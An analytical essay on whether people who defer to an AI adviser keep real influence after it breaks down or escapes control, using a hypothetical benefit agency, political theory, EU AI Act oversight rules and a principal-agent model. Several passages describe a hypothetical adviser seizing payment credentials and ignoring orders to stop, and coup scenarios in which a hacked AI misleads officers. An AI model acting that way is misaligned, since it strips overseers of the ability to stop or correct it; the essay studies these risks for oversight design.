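# Whether people who defer to an AI system keep real influence after it fails

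## What it means to keep influence after an AI system fails

Deferring to an AI system means acting on its output because the system produced it, without forming one's own judgement. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that people already rely on generative AI to summarise patient consultations, write software and assess job applications. Some of that reliance is deference. It is often reasonable, since some of these systems now outperform human experts. But systems fail, and someone who has stopped forming judgements may then have a position and a right of refusal that no longer affect what happens.

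In an imaginary case, the head of a public agency is responsible for paying housing benefit. For six years, an AI adviser has read the claims and produced a list every Monday of whom to pay and whom to refuse, which she signs. In the early months she read a sample of the files before signing, but she stopped because the adviser was right more often than her staff were. By law, no payment may leave the agency without her signature, so she still has all her legal authority when the adviser fails.

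### Two ways to fail

A breakdown is a failure in which the system gives wrong outputs or stops working. If no list arrives one Monday, the head knows at once. She needs a fallback, which is a way of getting the work done without the system. If, say, four senior clerks remember how to assess a claim from the rulebook, the payments go out late. Otherwise, tenants fall behind with the rent, and she still has full authority but no way to get the payments made.

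Wrong outputs are harder to deal with. Suppose employers change how they report wages, and the adviser starts counting back-pay as regular income, so thousands of people who qualify are refused. The head could suspend the adviser, have its makers restore last year's version, or tell her staff to reopen the refusals, and the adviser would not resist. But she does none of this, because the list looks the same as always and she doesn't know anything is wrong.

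An escape is a failure in which the system still works but the people responsible for it can no longer control it. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, similarly describes loss of control as a system straying so far outside its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. Suppose the adviser has obtained the credentials to release payments and now releases them whether or not the head signs. Its assessments may be as accurate as ever, but it continues when she orders it to stop. She can still try to stop it from outside by asking the bank to reject the agency's payment files, having the data centre cut the power, or telling her staff to stop supplying case records. Each of these works only if the adviser still needs what she withholds. Falling back on clerks would also help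 her less than it would after a breakdown, because the adviser would keep issuing its own payments alongside theirs.

An AI system can pursue the wrong aim without having escaped human control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) cite Air Canada's chatbot, which promised a passenger a discount that the company's policy ruled out. They class the case as misalignment, a mismatch between the system's apparent goal and the company's. Nothing in the case suggests that the airline had lost the ability to correct or withdraw the chatbot, so by the definitions above it was a breakdown.

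A human partner is any person or group that runs an AI system, relies on it or shares power with it. The head and the firm that maintains the adviser are both human partners of the adviser, but they can be in very different positions after a failure. For example, the firm's engineers may be able to roll back software that the head cannot log into.

### Deferring, and being able to do otherwise

Writers use "deference" in several senses. Herbert Simon wrote in *The Proverbs of Administration* (1946), a classic article on how organisations work, that a subordinate accepts authority when he lets another's decision guide him "irrespective of his own judgment as to the merits of that decision". By that standard the agency head is the adviser's subordinate every Monday, whatever the organisation chart shows. Philosophers have a strict version of this idea, the pre-emption thesis, in which a trusted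 authority's word replaces a person's own weighing of the evidence. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) develops a "total evidence" account of how much special weight a person should give to a recognised authority's view. A head who gave the adviser's list great weight, but still weighed it against the files, would rely on the adviser without deferring to it.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) reviews research that describes users ranging from instrumental reliance on AI to near-total deference. It also cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning. Deference can still be reasonable, as when people trust a calculator's sums without checking them.

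Work on AI safety uses the word "deference" more narrowly. Redwood Research's 2026 essay *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* applies it to handing AIs virtually all the work of building their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. In the essay, "full" deference means trusting the AI for everything and having no control over it, in the sense that people would be in trouble if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Applying that definition to the agency head would assume an answer to the question of whether someone who defers can still change the outcome. The word should therefore describe only how she decides and leave open what would happen if she decided otherwise.

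Formal authority is the recognised right to decide, which the head has both before and after the failure. Real influence is the ability to change the outcome in the direction one intends by choosing differently.

Six years of signed lists cannot show whether a head had real influence, because a head who would have stopped a bad list leaves the same record as one whose refusal the payment software would have ignored. The second head's refusal is what *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls a "pseudo-option", a choice that only seems to affect a system. The paper's examples are a stop button that does not work and a setting in which people by default ignore what the human overseer does.

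The test also requires that her choice change the outcome "as she intended." Suppose the head refuses to sign and all payments stop, because nobody in the building can assess a claim by hand. Her choice greatly changed the outcome, but not as she intended, since she wanted the right people to be paid. The power to halt a process therefore doesn't meet the test on its own, though it may be useful as a threat if it gets the maintenance firm to negotiate.

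### Control as setting goals and reaching them

The test concerns one choice at one moment. A fuller account of control helps show what a person needs to pass it dependably. Chin and colleagues complain that much of the literature on losing control of AI never says what control is. They define it as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals must be plausibly attainable and must not be a foregone conclusion. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that somebody wants. Under this definition, nobody is in control of a plan to travel faster than light, because the goal is unattainable. A lottery winner was not in control of winning, because luck is not reliable. Humanity does not control the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does.

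They also express the idea as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for pursuing it, and returns "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system can reliably bring it about. A person is in control of *g* if *f* returns "yes" for at least one system available to her. The term "system" is broad enough to include a room full of clerks. For the agency head, let *g* be making on-time payments to everyone who qualifies. Before the failure, *f* returns "yes" for the system made up of the adviser and the staff who process its list. After a breakdown, *f* returns "no" for that system, and she keeps control of *g* only if she has a fallback, meaning another available system for which *f* still returns "yes".

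After an escape, any fallback has to work in an environment that includes the adviser's unauthorised payments. Chin and colleagues draw on the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety, which holds that a system needs enough capacity to counter the disturbances it meets. Four clerks who could handle an ordinary month's claims may be far too few to handle those claims and also reverse the adviser's payments.

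People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues say that most discussion of the subject is about failing to constrain the AI itself, but they argue that disruption is enough for people to lose control. A court that receives more AI-generated fake evidence than it can check has lost some control over its work, even though no AI is running the court. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It shrank its workforce, then admitted that it had gone too far and started hiring again. The adviser that misreads back-pay is another example. It has gained no power, but the head can no longer do what her agency exists to do. The reverse is also possible. If an escaped adviser left the benefit payments alone and the clerks could manage, the head would have lost control of the adviser but would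 still control the payments.

The definition is very broad. By this standard, someone who misses a train has lost control, which Chin and colleagues accept. They treat control as a matter of degree that depends on whose control it is and at what level. The head might lose control over individual claims and still be able to decide whether the agency uses an adviser at all. They care most about whether a loss is recoverable, meaning that people can set new goals and rebuild the means of reaching them. The account therefore suits a question about what happens after a failure, even if it is too broad to distinguish catastrophes from minor losses.

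Reaching a goal reliably takes a control loop, which repeats three functions in order: sensing, decision-making and intervention. A thermostat, for example, measures the room's temperature, selects a response and switches the heating on or off, then measures again to check the effect. Any of these functions can fail. Sensors can break, sample the wrong people or deliver old figures. Decision-makers can fail to decide, or keep to a plan after the facts have changed. An intervention can come too late or be made in the wrong place.

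On an ordinary Monday, the adviser does the sensing and the deciding by reading the claims and drawing up the list. The head contributes to the intervention by signing. When the adviser fails, she has to sense and decide for herself, which she has not done for years, and get people to act on her signature.

### Notice, skill, standing and leverage

Four conditions follow from this. She must notice that the adviser has failed. She or her staff must have the skill to decide without it and carry out the decision. Because she works inside an institution, she also needs standing to intervene, meaning the recognised right to order this particular change. Authority to approve claims does not automatically include authority to switch off the adviser. Finally, she needs leverage over the system or the people who run it, so that the order takes effect.

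The counterfactual test alone doesn't account for the need to know about the failure. A head who knew nothing of the back-pay error might, on a whim, refuse to sign, and people might be better off as a result. But nobody could rely on that, and Chin and colleagues include reliability in what they mean by control.

The list of four was put together for this report to sort the evidence and is not an established theory. Chin and colleagues list four different "aspects of control": setting and resetting goals, a functioning control loop, requisite variety, and alignment between the goals of a system and those of its parts. The closest published parallel comes from Sterz and colleagues, who hold that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if she has causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation), self-control, and fitting intentions.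 Epistemic access covers notice and much of skill, while causal power covers leverage and, in most workplaces, standing. Fitting intentions are not needed here, because someone who would use her influence badly still has it.

Self-control is harder to leave out. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) adds that a threat from another person can undermine it, since that person then controls the overseer's actions. A head who signs under blackmail may see the fault, know the remedy and have full authority to order it. Her case probably belongs under leverage, because other people have more power over her than she has over them, though it doesn't fit perfectly.

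If any one condition is missing, the head can keep her title but lose her real influence. One condition is that she notices the failure. Even if the clerks are competent, the law is clear and the maintenance firm is obliging, she may sign the faulty list because it looks like every other list. She may even receive complaints from tenants and set them aside because the adviser has such a good record. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it.

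In another case, she does see the error, and the firm suspends the adviser by noon at her request. But the clerks can no longer assess claims because of deskilling, the loss of an ability through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. She can now only choose whether to use the wrong list or go without one.

Now suppose she has her clerks back but lacks standing. Under the ministry's rules, only a five-member technology board can suspend an AI system. The board decides by majority and treats her objection as a comment. Any three members form a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision (formal models of authority build on this notion). She has no vote. She still has the right to approve claims, and she can use it to approve the adviser's.

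An escape threatens leverage more than it threatens the other conditions for keeping influence. In this case, the head has noticed the problem, her staff can do the work, and her order to stop is legally valid, but the payments continue. The AI adviser no longer needs her signature, records or building, and the firm that used to run it cannot help.

Other people can sometimes supply what she lacks. Chin and colleagues allow for control by a group, and an agency may well keep influence that its head has lost. An auditor might notice the problem, a retired clerk might remember the rulebook, and a minister might have the right to give the order. These people have to find one another while the order can still help. An auditor's memo about back-pay does not help the tenants until it reaches someone able and entitled to act on it.

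## The view that people who defer can take their power back

The most hopeful view is that people who defer to an AI adviser have only lent it their power and can take it back after it fails. The adviser decides who gets housing benefit because the head signs its list, clerks enter the payments and a bank honours them. If they all stopped, it would decide nothing. Political theorists made this argument about kings and dictators long before anyone applied it to software, and its assumptions are easiest to see in their version.

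### Why rulers need the people they rule

Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* (about 1548) that real power always lies with the people, who can free themselves from a despot just by deciding to stop serving him. He thought a tyrant was kept safe by a handful of people close to him, rather than by guards and weapons. These few profited from his rule and controlled hundreds of others, who in turn controlled thousands.

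Two centuries later David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, was surprised that the many let the few govern them, and that people "resign their own sentiments and passions to those of their rulers". That is close to deference as defined here. Hume reasoned that because the governed always have superior force, only opinion supports their rulers. Even a sultan who could drive his subjects like animals had to persuade his own guards. According to *David Hume*, a synopsis of the essay from Cahiers pour l'Analyse, the opinions Hume had in mind were that government is to people's general advantage and that the rulers have a right to power or to property.

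Hannah Arendt (1969) argued in *Reflections on Violence* that power comes from people acting together and needs numbers, while violence needs only implements. She pointed out that governments have always had far better weapons than rebels, but this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers obey, so revolutions still happen. In Hungary in 1956, for example, the weapons changed hands within hours. Gene Sharp's *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* turned the idea into a theory of strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, in which rulers depend on the cooperation of the population and its institutions for every source of their power.

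Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A ruler's power consists of things that other people do, such as collecting taxes, guarding prisons and obeying orders.
2. People do these things because they think them right or useful, or out of habit or fear.
3. They could therefore stop.
4. If enough of them stopped, the ruler's orders would have no effect.
5. So the people can take the ruler's power away, even if the ruler has all the weapons.

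The argument applies surprisingly well to the benefit adviser. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, a review essay by Brian Martin, lists Sharp's sources of power as authority, human resources, skills and knowledge, intangible factors, material resources and sanctions. The adviser's authority is the staff's belief that its list is right. Clerks and engineers are its human resources and provide much of the skill and knowledge. The intangible factor is a six-year habit of signing on Mondays, and the material resources are electricity, servers and case records. The adviser has no sanctions of its own, because it is the agency that withholds a refused tenant's money.

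Refusing to act on the adviser's list makes its work worthless, and is usually easier than cutting its electricity. If an adviser can only give advice, its power rests entirely on people's opinion of it. Much of that opinion is the belief that following the advice is to their advantage, which is based on the adviser's good record. A failure the head knows about should quickly destroy that belief. The belief that the adviser has a right to decide because the ministry adopted it may last longer.

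Withdrawing cooperation from a faulty adviser is in some ways easier than withdrawing it from a dictator, because the adviser doesn't punish people who stop obeying. But withdrawing cooperation only stops things. When a government's power has collapsed, Arendt wrote, some group still has to be ready to pick it up and take responsibility. In her account, the French student revolt of 1968 exposed how weak the state was but led to no revolution because nobody was ready to take over. A head who rejects the list but has no clerks able to assess claims is in much the same position. The cooperation theory explains where her leverage comes from but assumes she has the skill to use it.

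### The right to override, in law

European law turns the idea into a design requirement. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits, so the Article would cover the adviser if the agency were in the EU. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do the overseeing must be able to:

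- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of the risk of automation bias in themselves;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

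Most of the list in Article 14 concerns notice and leverage. The right to disregard the output also gives the overseer some standing, at least on paper. The list omits the skill to do the work without the system, so a "safe state" for the benefit adviser could be one in which nobody gets paid.

None of this applies yet, because the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, delayed the high-risk rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before those rules would have started to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new timetable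 covers the part of the Act containing Article 14. According to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, many systems already on the market by those dates will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

### Control as ordinary engineering

A legal right to stop an AI system is useful only if people can build systems that stop when told to. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case that they can, even if AI becomes much more capable than it is today. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools.

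They argue that in safety-critical work, adoption trails technical capability by decades because institutions and regulators move slowly. That leaves time to find out how a system fails and to build controls around it. They also argue that people have options between checking every output and leaving the system alone. These include audits, fail-safes and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when its activity crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges already use circuit breakers to stop trading when prices fall too fast.

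They expect work to change accordingly. Machines now do much of what factory workers used to do by hand, and many workers now monitor the machines and deal with malfunctions. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

If this is right, people can defer on individual cases without losing overall control. The agency head could stop reading files and still set the rules for the adviser, have an auditor recheck two hundred random claims a month, and freeze the list whenever refusals jump by a fifth. The freeze might have caught the back-pay error even if she had noticed nothing, if enough employers changed their reporting at once, but it would have missed a slow change.

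Narayanan and Kapoor have kept to their position. They published a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, in September 2025 and renamed their newsletter after the thesis. In June 2026, they still described the newsletter's subject as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence".

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects much faster progress, disputes nearly all of this, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is close to meaningless or impossible, and that control is enough to manage the risk even if a system is misaligned. The dispute matters much more when a system tries to escape control than when it breaks down. A circuit breaker works on a faulty adviser because the adviser isn't trying to get around it. It might not work on a system that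 was trying to, and was better at computer security than the people who installed the breaker, but the two sides disagree about whether such a system is possible.

### Somebody has to stop first

The argument from cooperation depends heavily on the condition "if enough of them stopped". Suppose forty case officers process the adviser's payments, and the payments stop only if at least twenty-five of them refuse. An officer who refuses risks her job. Her refusal changes the outcome only if exactly twenty-four others refuse, because with fewer the payments continue and with more they stop without her. Let *p* be the probability that exactly twenty-four others refuse, *B* what stopping the payments is worth to her, and *c* her expected loss from refusing. On self-interest alone, she should refuse only if *pB* is greater than *c*, and *p* is usually small. So all forty officers may keep processing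 the payments even if they all want them stopped.

People who could bring down a government may not do it. Arendt noted that regimes with no power left have survived for years because nobody tested them. Masters controlled slaves who always outnumbered them because the masters were organised. People also obey out of habit. La Boétie observed that people first submit under force, but later generations obey willingly because they have never known anything else. A clerk who joined the agency in the adviser's fifth year may not think she can refuse the list.

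Deference to a single system could make coordination harder still. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes an imaginary army whose officers mostly take strategic advice from the same AI. Plotters hack the AI so that it tells all the officers that a coup has broad support and is already settled. Because they trust the AI, each officer then has reason to think that resisting alone is pointless.

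Defenders of the cooperation theory reply that people don't usually withdraw support one at a time. *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power* explains that Sharp thought a society's ability to resist came from its "loci of power", the groups and places that hold power outside the ruler's control, and was greatest when these were numerous and widely spread. For example, a union can call all forty officers out on strike together, and a bank can reject the payment file by itself.

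A stop button, the last item on Article 14's list, goes further because it cuts the number of people who must act from twenty-five to one. It can be seen as solving a collective-action problem in advance. Using it after a breakdown may also cause only modest trouble, perhaps a week of disruption and some awkward questions from the ministry.

This reply works well inside one organisation but less well between rivals. An army or AI company that switches off its system while its competitors keep theirs may fall behind. Even if all of them can switch off their systems, each may have a good reason to wait for another to do it first. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect this kind of competition to drive automation in militaries and AI projects.

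### Workers who do not refuse

The collective-action problem concerns whether people will withdraw their cooperation, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a case in which rulers no longer need it. Even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and a large workforce, and the reluctance of these people to carry out illegal orders has been an important check on power. If AI could do their jobs, a ruler could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. That would remove the check, and strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve little. The ruler could eventually replace even their original supporters.

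This objection disputes the first step of the argument, that a ruler's power consists of things other people do. Hume's sultan had to persuade his guards because they were men. Arendt wrote that only "robot soldiers" could reverse the dependence of violence on power, by letting one man with a push-button destroy whomever he pleased. She treated this as a limiting case, but Forethought treats it as a scenario to plan for. Its report estimates that AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of human-level systems by 2030, if those systems were as efficient as the human brain. It also cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots now cost $18 an hour to run and could fall below $1. A ruler also would not have to automate the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep everyone else from intervening.

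People could also lose leverage through changes in how governments are funded. Governments that rely on oil revenue tend to answer less to their citizens than governments that rely on taxes on their citizens. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that tax revenue from AI companies could have a similar effect.

Their scenarios mostly concern a human ruler who commands obedient AI, but the reasoning also applies to an AI that has escaped control. If the adviser could hire other AI systems to maintain its servers and supply its records, the staff could not weaken it by refusing to do that work.

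One reply is that this AI does not exist yet. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge that every risk they describe requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that most also require institutions to adopt it widely. Until then, rulers still depend on people, who can use that dependence to set the terms of automation. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that automation will happen slowly. But this reply gives up La Boétie's view that the people's power is permanent. It implies that people will lose that power once such AI is widely adopted, so they have to use it before then.

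A better reply is that people can choose to keep some of the dependence. Forethought recommends giving autonomous weapons hard-coded off-switches that a person can trigger remotely and that work even if the AI doesn't behave as expected. It also recommends buying military AI from several independent providers and splitting command over it, so that no one person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. A determined leader could try to remove these safeguards, but might have to overcome other powerful people who benefit from them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also argue that many would-be usurpers are opportunists who would never try unless an opening already existed.

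They also propose training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. The AI systems would then act like the soldier who won't fire on a crowd. This might well stop a coup, but it wouldn't show that people had kept their influence, because the decisive refusal would come from the AI.

### Overseers in name only

Ben Green objects to the legal version of the view. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies on government use of algorithms. Some restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, some required that officials keep their discretion, and others demanded "meaningful" human input. He compared the policies with research on how people work with algorithms, and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies expect. The policies then do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe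 to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift blame to the people who were supposed to oversee them.

The agency head fits this description closely. Because of her signature, the ministry, the courts and the tenants trust that a person is in charge. It may also be why the ministry was allowed to buy the adviser. If so, her formal authority helped create a situation where she has no real influence.

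Article 14 improves on a rule that only requires a human to sign. It requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", and providers must help overseers keep automation bias in mind. These requirements may not be enough, though. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act, by focusing on providers, does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce. A warning on the adviser's screen could meet that duty without changing how anyone reads the list.

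Narayanan and Kapoor's automatic controls avoid part of Green's objection, because a circuit breaker doesn't need an alert official to trip it. Someone still has to choose the limit and decide what to do once the system has stopped, but those jobs are easier than spotting one wrong refusal among thousands of correct ones.

Green's remedy keeps the power to refuse but moves it to the institution. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the remedy as requiring an institution to justify and evaluate an AI system, then submit it to democratic review and approval. In Green's version, the agency must also produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. This still lets people withhold cooperation, and they do so together, when refusing is relatively easy. But approval before adoption does little for tenants if the system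 fails six years later. To protect them, the approval would have to lapse unless the agency showed again, with its current staff, that somebody could catch the system's mistakes.

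## The view that people keep the office but lose the power

On a more pessimistic view, people who defer to an AI adviser keep the right to decide but lose the ability to use it well. The agency head can still sign orders and her staff will obey them, but she has no better list to offer than the one she was given. The pessimists ask what she would tell her staff to do instead, whereas La Boétie was concerned with whether people would stop obeying.

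### Rulers and their officials

The German sociologist Max Weber wrote in *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society*, that a political master facing trained officials is like a "dilettante" facing an expert. He thought this was true of a parliament, an elected president, a hereditary king, and even a people with the right to remove officials. An absolute monarch was in some ways in the weakest position, because he got all his information from the officials. Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees to abolish serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of an amateur.

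Officials also protect their advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber thought that they preferred a badly informed parliament and that they fought its attempts to question outside experts. An AI adviser could leave the head just as ignorant, even without a motive for secrecy, if nobody can follow how it produced its list.

Weber also thought that an established bureaucracy was among the hardest social structures to destroy. The people it governs can't easily replace it, because its work depends on specialist training, a fine division of labour and long practice. If it stops, chaos follows, and improvised replacements struggle to restore order. A single official can't stop it either, since he does only a small part of the work and only those at the very top can start or halt the whole. The benefit agency has a smaller version of this problem. After six years, its forms, payment software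 and job descriptions are all built around a list that arrives on Monday.

Weber did not think that being indispensable made anyone powerful. Slaves were indispensable to economies that ran on their labour, but they did not rule them. By the same reasoning, an agency that can't pay anyone without its adviser hasn't necessarily given the adviser any power.

He also noticed that a bureaucracy will work for whoever gains control of it. An occupying army only has to replace the top officials. Bismarck spent years removing every independent statesman from the Prussian government, then was surprised when his colleagues carried on calmly after he resigned. In this respect, an adviser that has broken down is easier to deal with than Frederick's officials, because it would apply any rule the head gave it, but she doesn't know which rule to give. An escaped adviser is much more like Frederick's officials,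 since it carries on as before whatever she decrees.

### Goals that change to suit the machine

Frederick knew what he wanted and could see that he hadn't got it. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner describes a loss that is harder to see, in which people's goals change to fit the technology they have. He calls this "reverse adaptation", which he defines as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

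Winner thinks most people take part in large technical systems at only one point. Consumers enjoy the product and staff run one component, but hardly anyone chooses a goal, picks a tool, uses it, and then judges the result by the original goal, as people usually imagine they do. Drawing on the French social theorist Jacques Ellul, he argues that people then treat the goal as already known and put all their effort into the means. Eventually they redefine the goal to fit the means, so that the wish to get around becomes the wish to own a car, and the wish to communicate becomes a need for a national telephone network.

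Measurement makes this worse. Winner's example is the computer-scored test that American students took to get into college, which could record only what they could show by pencilling in squares for four hours. Many students spent much of their last year of school practising for it. The test required no writing, and people began to worry that basic writing skills were declining. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were warning that schools would not value writing unless the test included it.

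Something similar could happen at the benefit agency, which began with the goal of paying everyone who qualifies. Suppose the ministry judges it by how many claims it settles by Monday noon and how consistently it treats similar claims, because the adviser makes both easy to measure. After six years, the head may consider a week good when both figures are high. The back-pay error doesn't affect either figure, since the adviser makes the same mistake quickly and consistently.

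This fits awkwardly with the definitions of control and real influence. The head may satisfy both, since she reaches the goals she sets and her choices have the effects she intends. But her intentions now come partly from the adviser, and the tenants don't benefit from her having them.

Winner denies that technology has broken free of human wants or that nobody controls it, and he sees no need to think that people must adapt in this way. He relies largely on illustrations, and the testing example only partly supports him. Teachers noticed what schools were losing and complained about it, which they would be unlikely to have done if their own goals had fully adapted to the test. So an agency could probably resist the pressure by keeping at least one measure that does not depend on the adviser, such as how many of the people it refuses are later evicted.

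The philosopher John Danaher raised a related worry in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), where "algocracy" means government by algorithm. He argued that public decisions need procedures that people can take part in and understand. If algorithms make a procedure too opaque for that, it loses legitimacy, even if the decisions are good. He doubted that either resisting or accommodating such systems would fully solve the problem. His objection would apply even to an AI adviser that had not failed.

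### Why better advisers get less checking

An economic model makes the pessimists' argument more exact. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority from "real authority", the effective control over decisions. In the model, a subordinate has real authority when his boss approves his proposal because she doesn't know enough to choose for herself.

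A principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) can carry out one project or none. All the projects look the same to both of them at first, and some are bad enough that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. The principal's best project is worth *B* to her. She puts effort into studying the options and learns what each is worth with probability *E*, but otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns what each is worth to him with probability *e*. His favourite project is worth *αB* to her on average, where *α* measures how well their interests match. In the simplest version, *α* is the probability that they have the same favourite, and she gets nothing from his if they differ.

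If the principal has the right to decide, there are three possibilities:

- With probability *E*, she is informed and picks her own favourite, which is worth *B*.
- With probability (1 − *E*)*e*, only the agent is informed. She approves his proposal, which is worth *αB* on average.
- Otherwise neither of them knows anything, and they do nothing.

If *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort, her expected payoff is

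*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

She should keep increasing her effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. This happens when

*B*(1 − *αe*) = *g*′(*E*).

The left side is what she gains by being informed. It is less than *B* because she would have received *αeB* on average by approving the agent's proposals without learning anything. She therefore gains less from studying the options herself when the agent is better.

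Aghion and Tirole don't specify a cost function for effort. A simple choice is *g*(*E*) = *BE*²/2, which gives *E* = 1 − *αe*. The principal's best effort is then 0.75 with a mediocre agent, for whom *α* and *e* are both 0.5, so she knows the options three times out of four. It falls to about 0.10 with an excellent agent, for whom both are 0.95.

They also treat *α* as fixed and above zero. Suppose a failure drops it to zero after the principal has settled on her effort, and she doesn't find out. The agent makes proposals as confidently as ever, but they are now worth nothing to her. She gains only when she happens to have studied the options herself, so her payoff falls to *EB* − *g*(*E*). The payoffs below are net of the cost of her effort and given as multiples of *B*.

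| Quality of the agent (*α* = *e*) | Her effort *E* | Payoff while the agent works well | Payoff after *α* drops to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The principal with the best agent has the highest payoff before the failure and the lowest after it. A principal with a mediocre agent loses about an eighth of her payoff when it fails, because she was still doing most of the work herself, while one with an excellent agent loses about nine-tenths.

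The principal chooses the effort that serves her best at every quality of agent, so this result doesn't depend on her being lazy or gullible. She keeps the right to overrule the agent, but she uses it only when both are informed and they disagree, which has probability *Ee*(1 − *α*). For the excellent agent, this probability is less than one in two hundred. If each Monday's list counted as one decision, the agency head would overrule her adviser about once every four years.

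Aghion and Tirole show that the agent, in turn, works harder when the head interferes less, because he is more likely to get his way. His extra effort gives her even less reason to check. They regard this as a benefit of leaving subordinates alone, and conclude that a firm does best if its managers are somewhat overloaded. The benefit probably doesn't carry over to an AI adviser, whose accuracy depends on its developers and its data rather than on how much the head interferes, although she would still save effort by not checking.

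Being busy has the same effect as having a good agent. If the principal has *m* similar agents and the same cost applies to her total effort, her effort on each is (1 − *αe*)/*m*. A head with five mediocre advisers would know the options for any one of them only 15% of the time. Aghion and Tirole also find that a principal is more likely to approve a proposal unread when the decision is urgent, as it is for the head, who signs her list on the morning the payments are due.

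### What she can do without knowing the answer

Even in this model, formal authority is worth something to an uninformed principal. Suppose one of the projects would do her real harm, and the agent has what Aghion and Tirole call "hard" information, which she can verify without effort once he shows it to her. She can then refuse to approve any project until he proves it isn't the harmful one.

The agency head could do this by refusing to sign until every denied claim comes with the wage records and the rule the adviser applied. A clerk who checked a few might well see that the adviser had counted back-pay as regular income. But if the adviser gives only a score for each claim, its information is "soft", meaning she can't verify it and has to treat it as a suggestion. Withholding her signature would then delay the payments without her learning anything.

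The head of the agency could also let the adviser act and reverse its decisions later. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and compare it to a country that lets its president decide but can impeach her. Reversal is disruptive, so the head would do it only if she found that the decisions had done more harm than reversing them would. If reopening a year's refusals would tie up the whole agency for a month, she might do it for ten thousand wrongly refused tenants but not for fifty. She would keep real influence over large failures but not small ones. She would also have to discover the failure in time, because back payment helps tenants much less once they have lost their homes.

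### Who gets the blame

People who have lost real influence can still be held responsible. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame even though she had limited control over the failure, and this protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally cut off part of the water supply, and the reactor shut itself down as designed. A relief valve opened to release pressure but then jammed open, and cooling water drained out. Emergency pumps started automatically, but a valve left closed after a test two days earlier blocked some of the pipes, and nothing in the control room showed this.

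The operators also had no direct reading of the water level they needed and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

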